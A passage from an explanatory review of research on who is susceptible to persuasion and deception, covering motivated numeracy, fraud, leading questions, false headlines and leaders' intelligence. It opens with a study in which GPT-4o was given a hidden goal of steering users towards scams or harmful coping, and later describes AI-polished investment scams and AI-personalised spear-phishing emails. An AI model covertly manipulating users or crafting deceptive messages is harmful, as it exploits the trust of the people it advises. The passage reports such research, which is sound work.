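In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied manipulation closer to the everyday kind. They asked 233 adults to imagine needing advice on either a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, or an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a probable scam and a cheap product with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options before and after talking to GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

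One version of the AI tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of steering the person towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

| AI's instructions | Moved to a harmful purchase | Moved to a harmful way of coping |
|---|---|---|
| Help the user | 28% | 13% |
| Hidden goal | 61% | 42% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 60% | 42% |

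(These figures come from the paper's results; its abstract gives a higher figure, 36%, for harmful purchases with the helpful AI.) The list of tactics did not change how often people moved to a harmful option. Most participants found the manipulative versions helpful, and in the purchase scenarios only 13% of those who used the second version and 29% of those who used the third mentioned a possible ulterior motive.

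Education did not predict who made harmful choices. Neither did familiarity with the topic, which fits what Jones and colleagues found about expertise. People with lower self-esteem made somewhat worse purchases. In the emotional scenarios, people who felt more bound by social norms and obligations made better choices. Sabour and colleagues did not measure need for cognition or intelligence, so their study can't confirm that enjoying thinking protects people.

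It is not strong evidence about self-esteem either. The analysis estimated 54 effects of personal characteristics and circumstances, 27 for each kind of scenario, not counting the effects of which AI people talked to. Chance alone would make two or three of these look significant, and only two did. The analysis also combined people who had talked to a manipulative AI with people who had talked to the helpful one, so a trait that goes with poor choices in both groups may have nothing to do with manipulation. The null result for education is weak too, because only 26 of the 233 participants had stopped at high school, while 86 had postgraduate degrees.

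## Knowledge and numeracy when the evidence is political

The unreliable advisers in the last section argued about canoes and sourdough, and probably few students cared which answer was right. People often do care in politics, and some psychologists think this changes the effect of ability, because a clever partisan is better at explaining away unwelcome evidence. Surveys seem to support this. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) lists American surveys in which the most educated, numerate or scientifically literate Democrats and Republicans disagreed with each other more than other partisans did, on questions such as the dangers of climate change and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003.

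### The skin cream and the gun law

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known experiment on why this happens. The researchers gave 1,111 American adults nine word problems to measure numeracy, which covers both skill with numbers and the habit of checking a first impression. Each participant then interpreted one table of invented results. In one version, the table described a trial of a skin cream (totals and percentages added).

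| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 84% |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than people who didn't. Users were more likely to get worse, since only 75% of them got better, compared with 84% of non-users. Two tempting shortcuts wrongly suggest that the cream works. One is to compare the 223 users who got better with the 75 who got worse, which ignores what happened to people without the cream. The other is to compare the 223 users who got better with the 107 non-users who did, which ignores that more than twice as many people used the cream as went without it.

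A second version swapped the column headings, so that the cream did work. In the other two versions, the same four numbers counted cities, sorted by whether they had banned concealed handguns and whether crime had fallen or risen. Across all four versions, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

More numerate participants did better on the skin cream problem, whatever their politics. Even so, only 48% of the more numerate half and 75% of the top tenth got it right. On the gun law problem, only 57% of the top tenth were right, and the benefit of numeracy depended on whether the correct answer suited the participant's politics. The next table shows how much more likely a highly numerate person (seven problems right) was to read the gun table correctly than a less numerate one (three right), according to the researchers' statistical model.

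| Participants | Correct answer suited their politics | Correct answer went against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | +32 pp (±20) | +11 pp (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | +21 pp (±16) | +3 pp (±16) |

Numerate people seem to have checked the tempting answer mainly when they disliked it. A numerate liberal whose first impression was that the ban had raised crime looked again and found the mistake, but tended not to check if the ban seemed to have worked. As a result, the most numerate people were also the most divided. Among them, partisans whose side the correct answer favoured were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than their opponents were, compared with 25 points among the less numerate.

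Kahan and colleagues inferred that people use their abilities to defend their group's beliefs. The researchers consider this rational for each individual, because one citizen's opinion about gun laws has no effect on crime, but an opinion their group rejects can lose them friends. On this view, better science teaching would not end disputes over issues like gun laws.

If that is right, intelligence would make people harder to persuade with evidence against their side, however good the evidence was. But the most numerate participants, who were the most divided, did at least as well as the less numerate on every version of the gun table, by the model's estimates. They were more divided because they got more answers right on one side than on the other. The estimated difference between the two gaps is also imprecise, at 20 percentage points with a margin of error of 16, and a moderator effect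 that is barely significant in a sample of this size is probably overestimated.

### What happened when others repeated it

Most later attempts did not find that numeracy widens the divide. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one independent success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. One of the mixed results was *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), in which Persson and colleagues tested 3,000 people. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, report that this replication found no general interaction between numeracy and ideology. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans a version of the task about immigration policy. They reported a motivated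 numeracy effect, but highly numerate participants were no more polarised than the others.

Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters replied that the replications might have failed because their samples were small and unrepresentative. A guest post on Kahan's site, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), also questioned whether one of the early failed attempts followed the original study closely enough to count as a replication.

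Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to address the objection about samples. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after one of the original researchers confirmed that the panel was suitable. Each participant saw Kahan's numbers presented as results from a study of one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer suited them or not (p = 0.94 for the difference).

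For gun control alone, the result leaned in the opposite direction to Kahan's. Political fit made a difference of 19 pp among the less numerate half and 2 pp among the more numerate half. Only about a fifth of the sample saw that version, and the contrast was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The result for taxation leaned towards Kahan's but was not significant either. Chance would produce some scatter in both directions across five issues.

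In Yu and Opfer's own experiment, on 1,000 Americans recruited online, numeracy significantly increased bias when people were classified by their prior beliefs about gun control, but not when they were classified by party and ideology. Numeracy also increased bias when people were classified by their prior beliefs about the skin cream, which is not a partisan issue but still one people had hunches about (57% expected a new cream to make rashes worse).

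That analysis was unplanned. Also, on two of the four versions, one of them about the cream, more numerate participants did *worse* than less numerate ones, which is hard to explain by motivation. A simpler finding is probably more reliable. Drawing the figures as two lines of equal length, shaded to show the proportions, raised accuracy from 43% to 56%, and it helped as much in the versions about guns as in those about the cream.

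*Motivated reasoning about climate change* found that more numerate people treated two fictitious studies with opposite conclusions more even-handedly. Its results were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed people's bias towards their own opinions. Need for cognition did not change that bias.

Together, the larger studies make it unlikely that numeracy generally increases political bias, but they also give little sign that it removes the bias. Misleading people with raw counts works better when the false conclusion suits their politics. Numerate people are harder to fool overall, but they seem about as susceptible to this added political effect as others. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2023) draws the opposite practical lesson from Kahan's, recommending that educators work on science literacy and critical thinking rather than on ideology.

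### Could unbiased people produce the same pattern?

Kahan's design has a problem that replicating its results would not fix. Switching a study's conclusion from "the ban cut crime" to "the ban raised crime" changes both whether it suits a reader's party and whether it fits what the reader already believes about guns. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that such experiments therefore cannot isolate political motivation. They apply the same argument to cognitive ability in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2020).

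Rechecking a surprising result is good practice. An engineer who calculates that a bridge weighs four grams will look for an error, but won't if the answer is four thousand tonnes. A liberal who expects gun bans to cut crime has the same reason to recheck a table that seems to show otherwise, and numerate people are the ones who will find the mistake. This would produce Kahan's pattern even if nobody were defending an identity.

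Prior beliefs can also make unbiased people disagree about how good a study is. In an invented example, Anna is 90% sure that gun bans cut crime and Ben is only 10% sure. Both read a study that concludes they don't, and both know that studies of this kind are right 80% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives Anna's new belief that bans cut crime as

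(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69.

The same calculation gives 0.03 for Ben. Anna now thinks the study has only a 31% chance of being right, while Ben thinks it has a 97% chance. Neither has made a mistake, and both have moved towards the study's conclusion, even though they look like partisans judging evidence by their politics.

Real people can do the same. Tappin and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment by Ziva Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking coffee to a disease in women. They rated the research more harshly than other people did, but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. So a study that only asks people to judge evidence can make them look more resistant than they are.

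For that reason, Tappin and colleagues measured beliefs directly. They had 501 Americans rate the probability that each of 16 political statements was true, half of them flattering to Democrats and half to Republicans. After each rating, participants saw the word "true" or "false", which they knew was correct two times out of three. They later rated the statements again. Someone who starts at 60% and sees "true" should end at 75%. Participants also answered puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose obvious answers are wrong. Scores on the test correlate with general mental ability.

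People who did well on the puzzles ended up closer to the correct probabilities. The rank correlation between score and error was −0.20, though it was only −0.06 with a second measure of error. High scorers responded more to welcome signals and less to unwelcome ones than low scorers did. This difference isn't evidence of bias, because low scorers had underreacted to welcome signals and overreacted to unwelcome ones, and high scorers were nearer the right answer in both cases.

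This is good evidence that reflective people don't automatically distort political information to suit themselves. It is weaker evidence about how they respond to arguments, because a one-word signal contains no reasoning for a clever person to find fault with.

Prior beliefs don't fully explain the effect of political fit either. Kahan asked only what the figures showed, so anyone who stopped at the shortcut was wrong whatever they believed about guns. When Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for prior beliefs about the issue, the effect fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 percentage points.

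### Zaller's account of political knowledge

An older theory offers an explanation for the survey results that doesn't depend on anyone misreading evidence. In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, the political scientist John Zaller adapted McGuire's model of reception and yielding to politics. He replaced intelligence with political awareness, which he measured mainly by testing people's knowledge of political facts. According to the summary in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023), awareness determines whether people receive a political message and also helps them see whether it fits what they already believe.

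The least informed people therefore miss most messages, and the best informed recognise and reject those from the other side. People in between receive many messages but often don't notice when one conflicts with their own views, so the other side can sway them most. In the invented figures below, both parties' messages reach people equally often, and anyone who receives a message from their own party has a 90% chance of accepting it.

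| Political awareness | Chance of receiving a message | Chance of accepting the other party's message | Moved by own party | Moved by other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The other party has most success with the middle group. The best informed are still the most partisan, because they take in nearly everything their own side says and reject nearly everything else. If the other party campaigned so heavily that 95% of people at every level heard its message, it would persuade the least informed most often (0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76).

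Surveys fit the prediction that informed partisans disagree most, but several other theories predict this too. The prediction that moderately aware people are the easiest to persuade is more distinctive. Zaller found this pattern in elections to the US House of Representatives, where moderately aware voters were the most likely to defect to the other party's incumbent. His evidence is observational, and he inferred reception from people's general political knowledge instead of checking who had heard which message. McGuire's critics raised an objection that also applies here: the peak can fall almost anywhere under the model unless a researcher knows beforehand how widely a message has spread. Eriksson and colleagues add that a theory in which opinions flow down from political elites does not explain where the elites get theirs.

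Experiments on working knowledge, which is what a person can recall about a topic, test the resistance half of the theory more directly. In the 1980s, Wendy Wood and her colleagues asked people to list their beliefs and experiences about subjects such as environmental protection. People who listed more were less persuaded by a message that opposed their view. They also paid more attention to the quality of its arguments, while people who could list little tended to judge it by its length. Later work by Wood's group suggested that knowledgeable people judged messages fairly impartially when they had no strong feelings about the topic, but used their knowledge to defend their position when they did.

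### Thirty-five moral policies

Eriksson and colleagues kept the outline of Zaller's model but replaced awareness with cognitive ability, and messages from elites with moral arguments that anyone might make. If people with higher cognitive ability are better at seeing which arguments fit their values, they should move towards whichever side has more arguments that people care about.

To test this, the team used a measure of how strongly the arguments favour each side of an issue, which they call its argument advantage. In an earlier survey, more than 100 people per issue had read a list of considerations, such as "someone suffers emotionally" or "someone is denied his or her rights", and ticked those that could justify supporting a policy and those that could justify opposing it. If 70% thought harm could justify supporting a policy and 30% thought it could justify opposing it, the policy's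 advantage on harm is 0.4. Averaging this with the equivalent figures for violence, fairness and liberty gives a score between −1 and 1. Scores were very similar between men and women, between liberals and conservatives, and across the United States, Israel and Brazil.

The opinions came from the General Social Survey, a poll of Americans, from 1974 to 2018. The researchers measured ability with the survey's ten-word vocabulary test. For each of 35 policies, they estimated how support varied with vocabulary among people of the same ideology, education, income, news reading, sex, race and age. The correlation between these estimates and the policies' argument scores was 0.85. People with higher vocabulary scores were more likely to favour legal abortion, for example, which had an argument advantage, and less likely to favour removing books about homosexuality from libraries, which had a disadvantage.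 Public opinion as a whole moved the same way, with support for removing the books falling from 40% in 1974 to 14% in 2018.

The correlation is across policies, so it means that the arguments predict which policies able people will favour more than other people do. It does not mean that a person's ability predicts their opinions nearly as accurately.

Vocabulary scores made practically no difference to conservatives' views on abortion. Among extreme liberals, the difference was so large that those with low scores were closer to conservatives than to other extreme liberals. This counts against Kahan's account, because if ability mainly served to defend a group's beliefs, able conservatives should oppose abortion more firmly than other conservatives. The evidence is weakened, though, because the favoured side of the argument is usually also the liberal side. Able liberals could be following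 the arguments, or they could just know better what liberals are supposed to think.

The study also cannot show that arguments influenced opinions. The researchers did not assign anyone to hear an argument and had no record of which arguments respondents had encountered. Vocabulary reflects reading and schooling as well as reasoning, and adjusting for years of education removes only part of their effect. The researchers acknowledge that media coverage over the five decades might explain both the argument scores and the opinions. Opinions could also have affected the argument scores, because people may find it easier to think of justifications for a view that educated people around them already hold.

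The score also leaves out arguments from authority, loyalty and purity, which conservatives value more than liberals do. Eriksson and colleagues defend this by arguing that nearly everyone cares about harm, fairness and liberty, while many people care little about the rest. But a high score then shows only that a policy fits those widely shared values, not that the arguments for it are sound.

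## Who is taken in by scams, leading questions and false news

Someone who sends their savings to a fraudster is plainly worse off, and almost any definition of manipulation covers what the fraudster did, whereas changing one's mind about gun laws may do no harm and may even bring a person nearer the truth. Research on who falls for deception comes from three largely separate fields, which study fraud, leading questions in police interviews, and false news headlines. They measure different mistakes, so an ability that protects people from one may not protect them from another.

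### Fraud victims who knew more about investing

The Consumer Fraud Research Group's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006) found that victims of investment fraud scored higher on financial knowledge than non-victims, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They interviewed 165 Americans who had verifiably lost at least $1,000 to an investment or lottery fraud, along with 150 randomly chosen people over 45, and asked eight questions about finance, such as what happens to bond prices when interest rates rise (they fall). Investment fraud victims got 58% of the questions right, compared with 41% for non-victims and 32% for lottery fraud victims.

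The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that knowing how bonds work doesn't help people resist sales techniques. Another possibility was that a fraudster can flatter knowledgeable targets by treating them as experts, which makes them reluctant to ask basic questions. The researchers had also analysed 128 recorded pitches that fraudsters made to investigators posing as elderly customers. The average pitch used between eight and nine influence tactics, most often the promise of riches.

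A duller explanation may account for much of the result. Fraudsters offer fake investments to people who have money to invest, and those people tend to know about investing. The chance of becoming a victim is

P(victim) = P(exposed to a scam) × P(taken in once exposed).

In a hypothetical example, half of knowledgeable investors receive a fraudulent offer and 4% of those recipients accept it, while 10% of everyone else receive one and 12% of those recipients accept. Then 2% of knowledgeable investors lose money, compared with 1.2% of everyone else. A survey of victims would make knowledge look dangerous, even though it cut the risk of accepting any given offer by two thirds.

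The investment fraud victims in the 2006 study were richer and better educated than non-victims. They were also more willing to listen to sales pitches from strangers and to attend free investment seminars. *Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims* found that financially literate investors, like fraud victims, traded often and held a lot of their money in stocks.

The Consumer Fraud Research Group tried to allow for this by picking out 73 non-victims who were probably active investors. These non-victims got 48% right, which roughly halved the gap and left it just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). But the matching was crude. A degree and an income above $75,000 were enough to qualify, so some of the 73 may never have invested.

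Differences in exposure to fraudsters may not fully explain who falls victim. *Predicting Fraud Victimization Using Classical Machine Learning* studied only investors and found that the odds of falling victim were 55% lower for those with poor investment knowledge. But knowledgeable investors may still have traded more, and so met more fraudsters.

By contrast, surveys of people who have already encountered a scam link low financial literacy to losing money. ThinkAdvisor's *Why Some Consumers Are More Vulnerable to Financial Scams* (2021) describes this link in a survey of 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam. Of these, 47% had ignored the fraudster, 30% had responded without losing money and 23% had lost money. The FINRA Foundation, a charity linked to the American brokerage industry's regulator, reports in *Insights* that in scams offering a chance to make money, people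 with degrees and higher incomes lost money more often, but people with higher financial literacy lost it less often.

These surveys are also incomplete, because they leave out victims who never noticed the fraud or won't admit to it. In the 2006 study, between 20% and 60% of the verified victims acknowledged their loss, depending on how the interviewer asked.

### Sending everyone the same scam

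Financial literacy is a form of knowledge rather than intelligence. Research on fraud and general mental ability comes mostly from older adults, because ability declines with age and fraudsters often target the old. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a review, cites a correlation of −0.30 between overall cognition and susceptibility to fraud, so the two share about 9% of their variation. *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* found that among people without dementia, those whose abilities had been falling faster were more susceptible. A decline one standard deviation faster than average had about the same effect as being five years older.

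Some other evidence is weaker. Judges, Gallant and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization*, surveyed 151 older Canadians and found lower cognitive ability among fraud victims. But participants rated their own abilities, and losing money to a fraudster could easily lower someone's opinion of their own mind. *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* found that, among 50 people already in decline, those who functioned better scored as more vulnerable, which is the reverse of what its title suggests. This may be because they still answered the phone and managed their own money.

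*Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults* (Beach, Czaja and colleagues, 2020) separated exposure from vulnerability by having everyone rate the same six scam scenarios. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) used a more realistic method, trying the same scam without warning on 644 people around Chicago, whose average age was 86. The researchers invented a government agency, the "US Retirement Protection Task Force", and in its name wrote to participants and then phoned them about suspicious activity on their retirement benefits.

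| | No contact with the caller | Spoke to the caller, sceptical | Spoke to the caller, taken in |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 441 | 97 | 106 |
| Cognitive score (sample average about 0) | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| With dementia | 14% | 4% | 14% |
| Financial literacy | 75% | 80% | 73% |
| Unawareness of scams (1 to 7) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Years of education | 16.0 | 15.7 | 16.4 |

More than half of those who spoke to the caller were taken in, meaning that they voiced no suspicion or gave away personal information. They are best compared with the sceptics who also spoke to the caller, because people who never picked up the phone didn't face the same test. The sceptics scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on cognition than those taken in, but most of the statistical evidence for a cognitive difference came from comparing the sceptics with the people who never answered. When Yu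 and colleagues excluded everyone with dementia, the differences in cognition and financial literacy were no longer significant, while the difference in scam awareness remained. Only about 90 people were left in each of the two groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit of intelligence, but its results make a large one unlikely.

A study of phishing emails, which pose as messages from a trusted sender to get people to click a link or reveal information, had a similar result. Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, sent 182 adults aged 18 to 90 two fake phishing emails a day for 30 days, without their knowledge. Older people were more susceptible, but none of the seven mental abilities the team tested, including reasoning, processing speed and several kinds of memory, predicted susceptibility across the whole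 sample. Poor working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information in mind) predicted greater susceptibility only among older people with a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Only 46 participants carried the variant and the result was barely significant (p = 0.04), so it needs repeating.

Cognitive ability better predicts who will detect fraud when people know they are looking for it. Zhang, Charness and Boot (2023), in *The Relevance of Cognitive Abilities in Fraud Detection*, gave 230 older adults without cognitive impairment ten short descriptions of situations, some fraudulent and some not. Reasoning, memory and processing speed together accounted for 14% of the variation in how well participants told the fraudulent situations from the others, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.37.

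But people who are good at spotting fraud when asked to look for it can still miss it in their inboxes. The participants in the phishing study also sorted 40 emails in the laboratory, and their skill at this correlated only weakly (−0.21) with how far they fell for the emails sent to their homes. People may not think to check whether an email is genuine when they are busy.

Intelligence may also protect people indirectly, by helping them learn from warnings. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investor Scams* (2024) cites an American study in which educational videos cut people's willingness to invest in frauds by 44%. The benefit faded over six months and was larger for people with higher cognitive ability and financial literacy.

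### Leading questions

If a police officer asks whether the dog barked when the thief opened the gate, the question implies that there was a dog. A witness who isn't sure may go along with it and later remember a dog. The forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson published a scale in 1984 to measure how readily people go along with such questions, mainly so that courts could judge whether a disputed confession was reliable.

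The examiner reads out a short story. *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* describes a version in which an attacker robs a woman of her handbag while she is on holiday in Spain. The person being tested recalls as much as they can, then answers 20 questions, 15 of which hint at something that wasn't in the story. The number of hints they accept is their Yield score. The examiner then tells them firmly that they have made errors, whether or not they have, and asks all the questions again. The number of answers they change is their Shift score. The two scores add up to a total between 0 and 35.

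Yield and Shift measure different weaknesses. Yield depends heavily on memory, because someone who remembers the story clearly can notice that a question doesn't fit it. Shift reflects pressure from the examiner. In an experiment by the psychologists James Baxter and Julian Boon, people changed more answers when a stern examiner told them they had made mistakes than when a friendly one did.

Gudjonsson expected less intelligent people to be more suggestible, since they tend to have poorer memories and fewer ways of coping with an unfamiliar task. In 1983 he found that both suggestibility scores fell as IQ rose. But the correlation appears only in samples that cover a wide range of ability, and it disappears when everyone's IQ is average or higher. The people who stand out as suggestible have IQs some way below average.

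Range restriction could explain part of this, but probably not all of it. People of average intelligence still accept some of the hints, so brighter people could do better, yet they don't seem to. Above a certain level of intelligence, suggestibility may depend more on factors that have little to do with it. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate* lists uncertainty about one's own memory, trust in the interviewer and the belief that one ought to know the answer.

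A wish to please probably matters too. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* tested 454 children aged 10 to 15. Compliance, the tendency to go along with what others want, had a correlation of 0.50 with accepting leading questions. Its correlation with IQ was only −0.03, so brighter children were about as compliant as the others.

The concentration of risk at the low end of the IQ range has had legal consequences. *Psychology Reading Room 1* recounts that in 1988 the Court of Appeal refused to hear Gudjonsson's evidence about Engin Raghip, one of three men serving sentences for the murder of a London police officer. In 1991 the court overturned all three convictions after hearing from three clinical psychologists. Its ruling opened the way for expert evidence on borderline IQ and suggestibility in cases of disputed confessions.

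### True and false headlines

Someone who believes few false headlines may be good at spotting lies, or may just disbelieve most things. Suppose one reader accepts 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, while another accepts 60% of true ones and 20% of false ones. The second reader falls for half as many false headlines, but if half of all the headlines are true, both readers are right 70% of the time. They are equally good at telling true from false, and differ only in how readily they say "true". In a study that used only false headlines, the second reader would wrongly seem more discerning.

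*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people made about 256,000 judgements. It measured discernment, the ability to tell true news from false, separately from the tendency to say "true". On average, people were right 68% of the time and didn't lean towards "true" or "false". The table shows how each factor changed discernment, which averaged 1.19 on the same scale, and the tendency to say "true". The factors use different units, so the sizes of their effects are only roughly comparable.

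| Factor | Effect on discernment | Effect on saying "true" |
|---|---|---|
| More analytical thinking | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Older age | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| More education | +0.07 (could be zero) | +0.10 |
| Headline suits the reader's politics | +0.10 (could be zero) | +0.29 |
| Headline seems familiar (six studies) | +0.16 (could be zero) | +1.03 |

The Cognitive Reflection Test, the set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, measured analytical thinking. Scores depend on both intelligence and the habit of checking a first impression, so the result doesn't show the effect of intelligence alone. In that respect the test overlaps with need for cognition, which gave students modest protection against wrong advice from an AI.

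The null result for education compares people with different schooling but the same score on the puzzles, because Sultan and colleagues put all the factors except familiarity into one statistical model. If schooling makes people more reflective, that benefit would show up under analytical thinking rather than education.

The meta-analysis also found a small version of the effect from Kahan's well-known gun-law experiment. A headline's political slant influenced analytical people's answers somewhat more than other people's, although analytical people were still more discerning overall. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is so modest, and note that studies with large, representative samples have failed to find it. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* didn't find it either. In that research, reflective and open-minded people were better at telling true from false, but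 they were no less biased towards their own side and no more reluctant to call a headline true.

All 31 experiments were American. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a research review, found that no type of person was consistently at risk and that the role of analytical thinking and education varied with the claim and the setting.

Older people were better at judging news headlines but more likely to fall for phishing emails. One possible explanation is that decades of following the news help people recognise an implausible story but not a forged message from their bank. Another is that the older people who join online studies are unusually comfortable with the internet.

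### When the clues disappear

Cognitive ability seems to help most when the message contains clues to the deception. A careful reader can see that a headline is implausible, and a witness with a good memory can notice that a question contradicts the story. The caller from the invented agency gave people far fewer clues. They needed to know that no such agency existed, or to hang up and check. This would explain why scam awareness was more reliable than cognition at distinguishing the sceptics from the people who were taken in. But this explanation relies on comparing studies with very different designs. A better test would use the same deception with and without the clues.

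AI tools can now do this cheaply, and the Behavioural Insights Team ran an experiment that comes close to such a test. It gave 2,010 Canadians $10,000 in pretend money to divide among six investments on a simulated social media feed, three of them fraudulent. One group saw conventional scams, with grammatical mistakes and promises of guaranteed returns. A second group saw versions that the researchers had improved with AI, which corrected the mistakes, polished the language and produced a video with a fake expert. The second group invested 22% more in the scams than the first. The next table shows the average amount people invested in the scams, grouped by how many financial questions they answered correctly.

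| Questions right | Conventional scams | AI-enhanced scams |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | $5,104 | $5,789 |
| 1 of 3 | $5,106 | $5,589 |
| 2 of 3 | $4,151 | $5,091 |
| 3 of 3 | $3,930 | $5,379 |

The most knowledgeable people put $1,174 less into conventional scams than the least knowledgeable did. For AI-enhanced scams the gap was only $410, and even the most knowledgeable put in more than $5,000, the amount they would have put in by splitting their money evenly. One would expect this if knowledgeable people had been relying on clues that the AI removed.

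The evidence is only suggestive. Few people scored zero and the researchers did not test whether the gap had narrowed, so chance could easily explain the difference. The AI versions also changed some of the offers, turning one into an AI trading scheme, so they may have been more attractive as well as harder to detect. Participants had to invest all their money, so nobody could decline to invest.

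A third group saw the AI-enhanced scams with warning labels from a simulated browser plug-in. The labels cut investment in the scams by 31% and helped people at every level of financial knowledge. Those who had answered no questions correctly invested $3,888, less than the most knowledgeable people invested in conventional scams without labels.

Personal details can hide a deception even better than good grammar. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared known phishing emails with emails that a language model had tailored to individuals using their public social media posts. People found the AI-written emails realistic and were less suspicious of them than of the known phishing emails, despite having a moderate knowledge of phishing. Among the 35 AI-written emails, the more personalised ones aroused less suspicion (a correlation of −0.49). The study compared kinds of email, so it can't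 show whether more intelligent readers did better. But if an email correctly mentions the target's colleagues and recent travels, even a very intelligent reader may find nothing wrong with it, and would have to contact the supposed sender some other way to check that it was real.

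## Leaders who are more intelligent than their groups

Research on leadership offers rough evidence on whether more intelligent persuaders do better, which experiments that give every target the same message can't provide. Leaders have to win people over to plans and decisions, and psychologists have compared leaders' intelligence with their success in well over a hundred samples. A few have also studied whether a leader can be too intelligent for a particular group. If so, the gap in intelligence between persuader and target would matter in its own right.

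### A weaker link than psychologists expected

In *Intelligence and Leadership* (2004), Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies pooled 151 samples from 96 sources and found an average raw correlation of 0.17 between intelligence and leadership. The correlation rose to 0.21 when they corrected for imprecise measurement, and to 0.27 when they also corrected for range restriction, which arises because people with low test scores rarely become leaders. Even at 0.27, intelligence accounts for only about 7% of the variation in leadership. Judge and colleagues concluded that the link was considerably weaker than psychologists had believed. Robert Lord and colleagues had estimated it at about 0.5 in a 1986 meta-analysis. A more recent review, *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, puts the correlation at around 0.20.

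Seeming intelligent may matter more for leadership than being intelligent. Judge and colleagues found that leadership was more closely related to how intelligent other people thought someone was than to test scores. Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts* describes an experiment in which groups of Berkeley students spent 45 minutes planning a business and then rated one another. They thought the people who talked most were the most intelligent, but those who emerged as leaders were not necessarily more intelligent than the rest.

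Judge and colleagues also found that intelligence test scores predicted objective measures of leadership, such as a group's performance, better than they predicted ratings by other people. Intelligence may therefore help leaders make good decisions more than it helps them win people over. But the correlation with ratings could also be weak because ratings rise with intelligence up to a point and then fall, so that the two trends partly cancel out.

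### Simonton's model

Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, proposed such a curve in 1985. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains how he built it in steps. Let z be the number of standard deviations the leader's ability is above the group's average, and let Φ(z) be the share of the group that scores below the leader, assuming scores are normally distributed.

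Simonton starts with usefulness. People accept a leader who solves problems better than they do, so a leader's influence depends on the share of the group that is less able:

usefulness = Φ(z).

This share grows more slowly as the leader's IQ rises above average. On a scale with a standard deviation of 16 points, raising the leader's IQ from 100 to 116 increases the share from 50% to 84%, but another 16 points increase it only to 98%. If nothing else mattered, extra intelligence would never do harm, but it would eventually stop helping much.

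However, people may not understand a leader who is far above them. Simonton assumes that they can follow someone up to one standard deviation more able than themselves. The share of the group that is less able than the leader but still able to follow is then

comprehension = Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1).

This share peaks at 38%, when the leader's intelligence is half a standard deviation above average. Beyond that, the leader incurs the comprehension penalty, losing more of the less intelligent listeners than they gain among the more intelligent ones.

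Finally, more able rivals can point out a leader's mistakes. Their share of the group is 1 − Φ(z), and Simonton subtracts it:

net influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)].

To find the best value of z, set the derivative to zero. This gives 2φ(z) = φ(z − 1), where φ is the height of the normal curve. Since φ(z − 1) / φ(z) equals e^(z − 0.5), the best value satisfies e^(z − 0.5) = 2, so

z = 0.5 + ln 2 ≈ 1.19.

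On the usual IQ scale, which has a standard deviation of 15, that is about 18 points above the group's average. The table shows the formula's results, rounded, for a group with an average IQ of 100.

| Leader's IQ | Less able than the leader | Less able but able to follow | More able than the leader | Net influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 34% | 50% | −16% |
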